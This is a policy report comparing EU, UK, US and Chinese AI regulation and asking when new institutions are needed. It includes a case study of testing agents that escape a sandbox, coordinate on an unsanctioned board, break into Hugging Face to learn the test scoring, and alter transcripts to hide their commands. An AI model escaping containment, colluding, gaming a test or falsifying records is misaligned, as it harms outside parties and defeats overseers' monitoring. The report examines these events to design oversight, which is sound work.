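Developers can sign the code of practice, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this in another adequate way. Most leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

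That chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also report each model's risks to the AI Office, normally by the time of release. After a serious incident, they must file a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

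The regime is weakest on models that a company uses only internally. Its duties apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use normally doesn't count as doing so, unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Signatories of the code also agree to assess risks during development, but this mainly helps with models they intend to release. A company could train a model, use it to speed up its own research, and argue that the Act doesn't apply.

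The rules for high-risk systems don't have this gap, because they also cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. For example, they apply to an employer that builds a program to filter its own job applications. EU law therefore covers that program more clearly than a frontier model that its developer never releases.

### Britain's regulators and its testing institute

In March 2023 the British government decided against a general AI law. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply these under their current powers. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for instance, and the financial regulators with AI in banks. The government gave the principles no statutory force, but in 2024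 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans for applying them.

This approach has the advantage that each regulator already knows its field. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that no regulator has comprehensive responsibility for large parts of the economy, such as recruitment. Nobody was responsible for frontier models as a whole either.

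The AI Security Institute partly fills this second gap. It began as a government taskforce in 2023, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. Its researchers test frontier models, often before release, for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. They also study whether developers' safeguards work.

The institute has no licensing powers, so it depends on developers for early access to models. A developer can decline a test, limit what the researchers see, or release the model regardless of what they find. The arrangement has produced a lot of useful evidence so far, but it would be least reliable when a developer had something to hide, which is when it would matter most.

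Britain's Labour government, elected in 2024, promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it hadn't introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out a plan for Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

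Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a domestic bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

Britain could draft its bill while the compact is being negotiated and amend it to fit the result. There is a sensible argument for waiting for the compact, since American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models and a British law would do little about a model trained and used in California. But waiting would lose Britain a year or more, and international principles don't bind a company until a government puts them into its own law. The United States, for example, voted for the UN's new rules for driverless cars but still has to carry them out through its own process.

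### What can American agencies do without a new law?

US agencies can regulate AI within their own sectors, as the FDA does for medical software and NHTSA for driverless cars. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and in 2026 it used this power to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

If a developer says that outside experts test every model before release and then skips the test, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would have a much harder case against a developer that never promised a test, since no federal law requires one.

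A president can also extend an older statute to AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress did not vote on either the order or its revocation.

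The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American counterpart to Britain's institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

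The White House became more active in the autumn. On 29 September, President Trump and top AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Earlier that month, Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". In October, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told one of its members to set up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

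*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also says that a licensing system would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach, so developers evidently take the government's wishes seriously before they release a model.

Informal pressure like this can work quickly, whereas Congress would have needed months to impose the same deadline. But it doesn't give a developer a published standard to meet or a clear right of appeal, and the public can't tell whether the White House has stopped a model for safety or for some other reason. The president dismissed the risks in early September and signed an accord at the end of the month, and he could change his mind again.

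### State laws on frontier developers

California's Senate Bill (SB) 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers without requiring them to get their models approved. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

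The law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. It also bars retaliation against employees who report certain dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

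*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If a government acts too early, it may lock in bad rules, but if it waits, people may be harmed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which officials can use to check the companies' claims and write better laws later.

SB 53 is much stronger on disclosure than on checking. It doesn't require an outside audit or let the state block a release. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, far less than the €600 million in the European example. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

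New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the Act much closer to SB 53. It still differs from SB 53 in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, allowing penalties of $3 million for repeat violations, and having a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversee developers. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

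CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging agreement between American states and Europe that developers should write, follow and publish safety frameworks. It finds that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but fall below California's threshold.

Definitions matter as much as thresholds. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model but hasn't used it to hurt anyone. A developer that had signed the European code would have five days to report the theft. In California, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident, because theft counts only if it results in death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an early federal draft didn't require actual harm. However, the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which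 the state laws include.

California may soon go further. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns and "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without human help. It also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

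### Three federal bills

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, adding to the proposals for regulating AI already circulating in Congress, Roll Call reported. The draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it a partly regulatory role, and blocked many state AI laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

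In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organisations" to examine developers. The bill treated the theft of a model as a critical incident even if no one was hurt, and also covered models that deceive their developers. It used California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

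The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a dangerous model, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains. But it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By September the bill was pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November. It would set a federal minimum and let states go further, and it adds recursive self-improvement as a kind of catastrophic risk. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

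That same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Maloy is a Republican, so the act is the only one of the three current proposals with support from both parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act came out on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe several important differences:

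| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised proposal | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Approval | No general licence, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required before release | The Commerce Secretary could block a model judged unacceptably dangerous |
| Evaluation | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff placed inside companies |
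| Binding federal safety standards | No | Through the licence | Yes |

Under MONITOR, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it. Under the other two, the government would have to intervene to stop a release. A licence therefore protects the public better when the regulator is overworked, but the delays also do much more harm to developers, a problem that the nuclear regulator's critics raise too.

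Choosing an evaluator involves a similar trade-off. Private organisations can hire quickly and pay more than the government. But if developers choose and pay their own evaluators, an organisation that fails too many models may lose customers. Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for money, though there may be too few of them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, and the Commerce Department would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay very high salaries.

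SAFE is also the most ambitious on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company's agent broke into a hospital's computers while working on an unrelated task, the hospital wouldn't have to show that the company intended the break-in. Hashim and colleagues report this kind of liability only for SAFE. Civil penalties, by contrast, punish a breach of the rules but don't compensate the hospital. The July version of FRONTIER included them, and SAFE would as well, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

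SAFE's evaluators would also test models before companies deploy them internally, as well as before release. CAISI could require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could prohibit fully automated AI research. These provisions are the clearest attempt in any of the bills to address a danger that arises before there is a product.

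Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after the president signed it, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. FRONTIER's July version gave the new regulator only 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules. By comparison, the NRC took 17 months just to turn its published proposal for advanced reactors into a final rule.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Companies are also proposing their own bills. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft, and Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is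 today.

### China checks public services before launch

China introduced a check before release without passing a general AI statute. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. The final version took effect that August, under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

A company must complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The supporting technical standard requires the company to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

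The numbers make the test easy to apply, but many of the 31 risks the standard lists concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination or the infringement of people's rights. A model could pass and still be very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover a laboratory that used a powerful model only for its own research.

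China moved from a draft to binding rules in about four months, far faster than any of the Western processes described earlier. Its regulator had broad powers and didn't need agreement from a legislature or an industry committee. The regulator softened the text after public comment, partly by adding the exclusion for internal development. Still, the speed is hard to separate from a political system in which companies have few ways to challenge the regulator. The rules' main purpose was also to control what the public reads.

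The table compares the powers that exist, or will exist from January 2027, with those in the SAFE AI draft.

| Regime | Who can demand evidence? | Who can stop a release? | Who can act on systems used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (rules start in 2027 and 2028) | National authorities, notified bodies, and agencies such as EASA | Assessors before sale where the law requires approval; national authorities afterwards | National authorities, if the use is high-risk, such as hiring |
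| EU, general-purpose models | The AI Office | The Commission, once the model is on the market | Unclear if the developer never puts the model on the market |
| UK | Sectoral regulators in their fields; the AI Security Institute only by agreement | Sectoral regulators for products in their fields; nobody for a model as a whole | Sectoral regulators in their fields; nobody for frontier models in general |
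| US federal law | The FTC and sectoral agencies; CAISI only by agreement | Sectoral agencies for some products; no agency has a general power over models | No agency has a general power over frontier models |
| California, SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries | Nobody under this law | The state receives risk summaries but can't order a developer to stop |
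| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody under this law | Nobody can order a developer to stop under this law |
| China, generative AI measures | The Cyberspace Administration | The Cyberspace Administration, for services offered to the public | Nobody under these measures |
| US, SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |

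## When should AI rules extend an existing regime, and when do they need a new institution?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that the country needed a new agency to license the most capable AI models, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Policy researchers have argued about the idea since, often with different kinds of agency in mind. An agency that regulated every use of AI would be very different from one that supervised a handful of frontier developers.

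### The case for existing regulators

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, CSET researchers Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels argue for extending existing regimes. They point out that most areas where people use AI already have a regulator. The FAA, for example, must set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their equipment, whether or not the equipment contains AI. An existing agency can start using such powers at once, without waiting for Congress to create a new one.

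They also think it is easier to teach specialists in many fields about AI than to teach AI specialists about all those fields. If a company wanted to sell a program that adjusts hospital ventilators, the FDA would have to train its ventilator experts in machine learning, while an AI agency would have to learn about ventilators, and then about aircraft, mortgages and every other field it regulated.

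*The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the free-market R Street Institute, adds that the harm depends on the use, and that the risks of AI in policing have little to do with its risks in music or gaming. It argues that an agency responsible for all of them would duplicate dozens of others and become a "shadow legislator". The paper says anyone proposing a new agency must identify a need for unique expertise that no existing agency meets and explain how the new agency would avoid capture, meaning that it ends up serving the companies it regulates.

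R Street thinks an AI agency would fail both tests. Companies that helped write its first rules could make them expensive for smaller rivals to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

But those conditions would still exist if the FDA or the FAA did the regulating, and R Street accepts that all agencies tend towards capture. One advantage of a sectoral agency is that it hears from more kinds of company. Airlines and hospitals have their own reasons to complain if the agency is too lenient with an AI supplier.

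Corrigan and Daniels concede that many agencies need more technical staff and new ways of testing, and that some uses of AI probably fall outside every agency's powers. In 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Corrigan and Daniels think this may favour using existing powers, because companies could challenge a new regulatory process in court. But the decision could equally weaken existing powers, because an agency that stretches an old definition, as the FDA did when it treated a salmon's DNA as a drug, now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

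### The case for a new institution

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues for a specialised agency in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He accepts that existing regulators will deal with the effects of AI in their own sectors, but says their separate decisions don't form a coherent national policy. He also doubts that industrial-era statutes, such as the Federal Trade Commission's main one from 1914, are adequate for regulating AI.

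Wheeler thinks existing laws are enough for familiar abuses, such as fraud with a cloned voice or discrimination in hiring. He is wary of licences because they can protect the companies that already have them. The agency he proposes would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help draft a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough, and penalise companies that broke it.

In a 2017 article, *An FDA for Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an approach closer to drug regulation. His agency would sort algorithms by risk, set standards, and require approval before sale for the most dangerous ones. R Street replies that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, which would make many assessments obsolete before they were finished. The FDA's experience partly supports this objection, although the agency can approve some updates in advance through predetermined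 change control plans.

Anderljung and colleagues focus more narrowly on frontier models. They argue that serious risks can arise while a company is developing one, not only when someone uses it in a safety-critical sector. Requiring a licence to release a model might therefore come too late to prevent its theft or dangerous use within the company.

They give two precedents for regulating at this earlier stage. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate in the United States and must operate under restrictions, even though its builder isn't selling it. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, follow rules on handling them and accept inspections.

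Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other approaches can't control. They warn that premature rules could become fixed and could burden safety research, and that a regulator without enough expertise is easier to capture. They argue for new powers but take no position on whether a new or an existing agency should use them.

R Street's objections are much stronger against an agency for all AI than against this narrower proposal. A body that supervised only frontier developers might pass R Street's first test, because measuring how well a model can hack computers, and keeping it contained meanwhile, takes unusual expertise that the FDA and FAA have little need for in their ordinary work. The second test would be harder to pass, because the body would deal with very few companies and would probably hire from them.

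### Could governments license private regulators?

Clark and Hadfield, both affiliated with OpenAI at the time, propose a third approach in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcome it wants and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them.

For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator could then look for risky driving in data from its clients' cars, while another developed a different method. Car companies could switch regulators to save money or effort, but a regulator whose clients exceeded the maximum rate could lose its licence. The government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

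In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) present such markets as a solution to two problems. Governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, but if industry writes the technical standards, private companies make value judgments that elected governments should make.

The original paper acknowledges that a private regulator might help its clients cheat, and that competition among regulators requires enough clients, which is difficult if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. It cites the 737 MAX and the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings about relying on private parties.

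Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest. Weil would instead require liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing the risk would have their own money at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers the fear that effective private regulation would stop governments from building their own expertise. It answers that private and government regulation can also support each other, because private regulation may work better when companies expect the government to step in if it fails.

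A regulatory market also needs outcomes that the government can measure. Cars crash often enough for the government to compare one private regulator's clients with another's. But suppose a good regulator's clients would cause a catastrophe once in 500 years on average, and a bad regulator's clients once in 50. The bad regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record over five years, so the government would have to judge the regulator's methods, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

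Some American states are trying a version of the idea anyway. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot for independent verification organisations, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). Semafor reported in September that California had passed a framework for such organisations to test frontier models before release.

Hadfield doesn't regard private oversight as a substitute for government. Hadfield and Freedman say in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that some tasks belong to government alone. Hadfield (2026) proposes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments register frontier models and autonomous agents. In an opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, she supports the federal bill that would license verification organisations.

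### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

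METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated program scored the test.

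OpenAI had warnings before the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation of the same kind but advised there was no need to stop the evaluation. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down, made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July.

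The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Which rules applied before the attack?

| Law | Before the break-in | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers had to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No duty to report this incident, according to KQED |
| Computer-crime law | Banned unauthorised access to computers | Prosecutors could investigate, but would have to deal with the question of intent |
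| California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws | Imposed general duties, with no inspection or permit | The attorney general sued |
| Federal consumer-protection law | Banned unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC demanded documents |

SB 53 was the only one of these laws written for frontier models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and this incident did neither. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that may be too simple. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, except in evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking.

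Computer-crime laws cover break-ins, but they generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack another company. An expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion would probably have been a crime if a foreign state had carried it out.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the intrusion ended. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It relies on the state's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, a much older claim against activities that interfere with rights the public shares. Nuisance law can cover internal research because it addresses effects on outsiders, whether or not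 anyone sold a product.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties for 80 incidents would be only 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Counting each misled customer separately would produce a far larger sum.

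OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The FTC demanded documents as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer-protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). But a company can run a dangerous experiment without deceiving its customers.

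### What could investigators find out?

The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour exists because OpenAI invited METR in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming and removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

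But OpenAI chose the period that METR examined and could remove non-public information. The investigation didn't cover the company's response. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions during drafting. An official investigator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't need an invitation. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

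Legal powers don't guarantee quick answers either. California's attorney general says OpenAI responded to subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. The date of discovery is also in dispute. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says the company detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

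A regime that began at the point of sale would have missed most of this. The main model was not for sale, and an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would normally have covered the version customers use, with its safeguards on. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* even says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which shows how strong the habit of thinking about products is. Some product regimes do cover testing before sale. Aviation's rules for experimental aircraft, for example, apply to test flights because a prototype can crash and injure people on the ground.

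### Five tests

These questions can help a government decide whether to extend an existing regime:

1. Does an agency have jurisdiction where the harm arises? If not, a legislature has to give the power to someone.
2. Can the agency state the purpose of the old requirement without mentioning the old technique? If it can, a new means of compliance may be enough. If the purpose itself doesn't fit, the rule has to change.
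3. Is there a baseline for judging whether the new method is as safe as the old one? Without one, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before engineers can show compliance.
4. Can the regulator obtain the evidence, understand it and stop the activity? Money and hiring can fix a lack of understanding, but the other two usually require legal powers.
5. Can it act before the harm occurs? If its normal procedures are too slow, it needs interim powers or advance conditions.

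Nobody has published these five tests as a set. The first builds on Corrigan and Daniels's argument about existing powers and on R Street's advice to look for risks that current agencies don't address. The second and third generalise the FAA's procedure for alternatives to DO-178B. Anderljung and colleagues discuss the information, expertise and sanctions that enforcement needs, and Wheeler stresses speed. This report combines these ideas and attaches a remedy to each answer, but no study has checked the result against a large set of past cases.

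When a test fails, Congress could give an existing agency the missing power, as it did for medical devices in 1976, rather than create a new one. The case for a new institution is strongest when several tests fail together and no existing agency has related work or staff to build on.

| Test | Diagnostic model sold to hospitals | Cyber-capable model used only by its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Yes, the FDA | No US agency supervises the activity in advance |
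| Purpose | Safe and effective for its intended use | Experiments should not harm outsiders, but no federal AI rule says so |
| Baseline | Doctors or existing devices on the same cases | None agreed |
| Evidence, judgement and power to stop | Strong before sale, weaker afterwards | Mostly voluntary access, and no routine power to stop |
| Time | Usually, if the company plans its updates | Probably not |

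### A model that gives diagnostic advice

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that reads a patient's symptoms and test results and suggests possible causes of chest pain. The company claims that the model recognises dangerous causes at least as well as emergency doctors do, and the FDA decides that the product is a medical device.

The FDA already knows what it needs to protect, and it can set a baseline. The company could test the model on 500 dangerous cases it hasn't seen before and compare the result with doctors' performance. If doctors recognise 90% of such cases and the model recognises 93%, the model's 95% confidence interval is about 90.8% to 95.2%, which is above the doctors' rate. The FDA would still want to know about false alarms, rare conditions and whether doctors follow bad advice, but it has specialists who can ask about these.

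Regulation becomes harder later if the product runs on another company's general-purpose model and that company updates the model. The FDA could require the device maker to use a fixed version and repeat the tests before switching. The agency might need new powers to collect data after sale, but those would fit within its existing regime.

An ordinary chatbot that gives the same advice fails the first test if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use. Congress could broaden the definition of a device to cover chatbots that people commonly use for diagnosis. The FDA would then have to decide what to do about a product that also writes poems and computer code, which the agency has no reason to regulate.

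### A cyber model that never leaves the company

The second model is better than most professionals at finding security flaws, and its developer uses it only for research. Because no hospital, airline or bank buys it, no regulator of those industries would normally examine it. A regulator could respond after an attack on a hospital, but it might have no authority over the laboratory where the attack began.

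European law may be somewhat broader. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the AI Act covers internally deployed AI systems with only narrow exceptions. It adds that the practical details of these duties have not been worked out, and that the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models may not apply.

The baseline is a problem too. A developer might show that an agent has only a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping during a test, which sounds reassuring. But OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one escapes is

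1 − 0.9999^20,000,

or about 86%. To bring that down to 1%, the chance for each agent would have to be about one in 2 million. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, aren't independent, so even this calculation could be too optimistic. A sandbox that held the last model may not hold the next one.

The evidence can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, to disguise which commands they had run. An inspector would therefore need records that the agents couldn't change and the skill to interpret them.

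Timing is the clearest failure. Only two weeks passed between the June alert and the intrusion at Hugging Face, so a regulator that first heard about the problem in a quarterly report would have been too late.

This case calls for new statutory powers. The law could require a developer to notify a technical regulator before running dangerous tests, meet a containment standard, keep protected logs and report an escape within hours. The regulator would need the power to inspect the laboratory and order a pause. The rules for dangerous pathogens are a better model here than the rules for selling medical devices.

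OpenAI ran this evaluation to learn what safeguards its models needed, and a developer that had to wait months for permission might test less. It would be better to approve a developer's containment and procedures once, then let it run tests within agreed limits. The developer would have to ask again before removing more safeguards or connecting the tests to other systems.

### A central technical body with sectoral regulators

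The two cases suggest a mixed design. The FDA would keep regulating the diagnostic product, and a technical body would supervise dangerous work inside frontier developers. That body could also help the FDA and other agencies with general-purpose models. R Street concedes that collecting technical expertise in one place may have some advantage, though it thinks decisions about particular uses belong elsewhere.

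For example, the technical body might find that a model invents a fact in one of every 200 answers. The FDA could accept that rate for a draft leaflet that a nurse checks but reject it for software that sets insulin doses. The FAA could use the same result to assess a tool that summarises weather reports. Neither agency would need its own laboratory for frontier models, and the technical body wouldn't have to decide what counts as good medicine.

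Sharing the work creates risks. An agency might treat a general test as proof that a particular product is safe, or rely on results from a version that the developer has since replaced. Information can also become fragmented, as it did at the FAA during the certification of the 737 MAX. The law would have to specify who leads. A sensible rule would have the sectoral regulator lead on a fault in one product, and the technical body lead on a fault that appears in several sectors or before release. Each would have to tell the other about serious incidents.

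A purely advisory body would be easier to set up, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that one can do useful work quickly. Such a body could supply the missing expertise but would have no power over how companies use AI internally. Giving it that power might make companies less willing to share information voluntarily, so the statute would also have to guarantee access to that information. The pending federal bills would put such a regulator inside the Commerce Department, where it could use existing staff but would be part of a department that also promotes American business.

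Private verifiers could do some of the testing, and the technical body could check their work. This makes most sense for the many products built on AI. Frontier developers are so few that a government with enough specialists could examine all of their most dangerous models itself, and a verification market with so few customers would have trouble staying competitive.

A modest first step would be to register frontier models when training begins, so that officials at least know an internal model exists. Registering agents would help less in a case like Hugging Face, because agents using stolen credentials are unlikely to identify themselves correctly.

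A separate investigator could examine serious incidents, as Britain plans for self-driving cars. The technical body might have approved the laboratory's containment or missed a warning, so it shouldn't be the only judge of what went wrong. The investigator would need the right to preserve logs and interview staff from the first day, including at companies that hadn't invited it.
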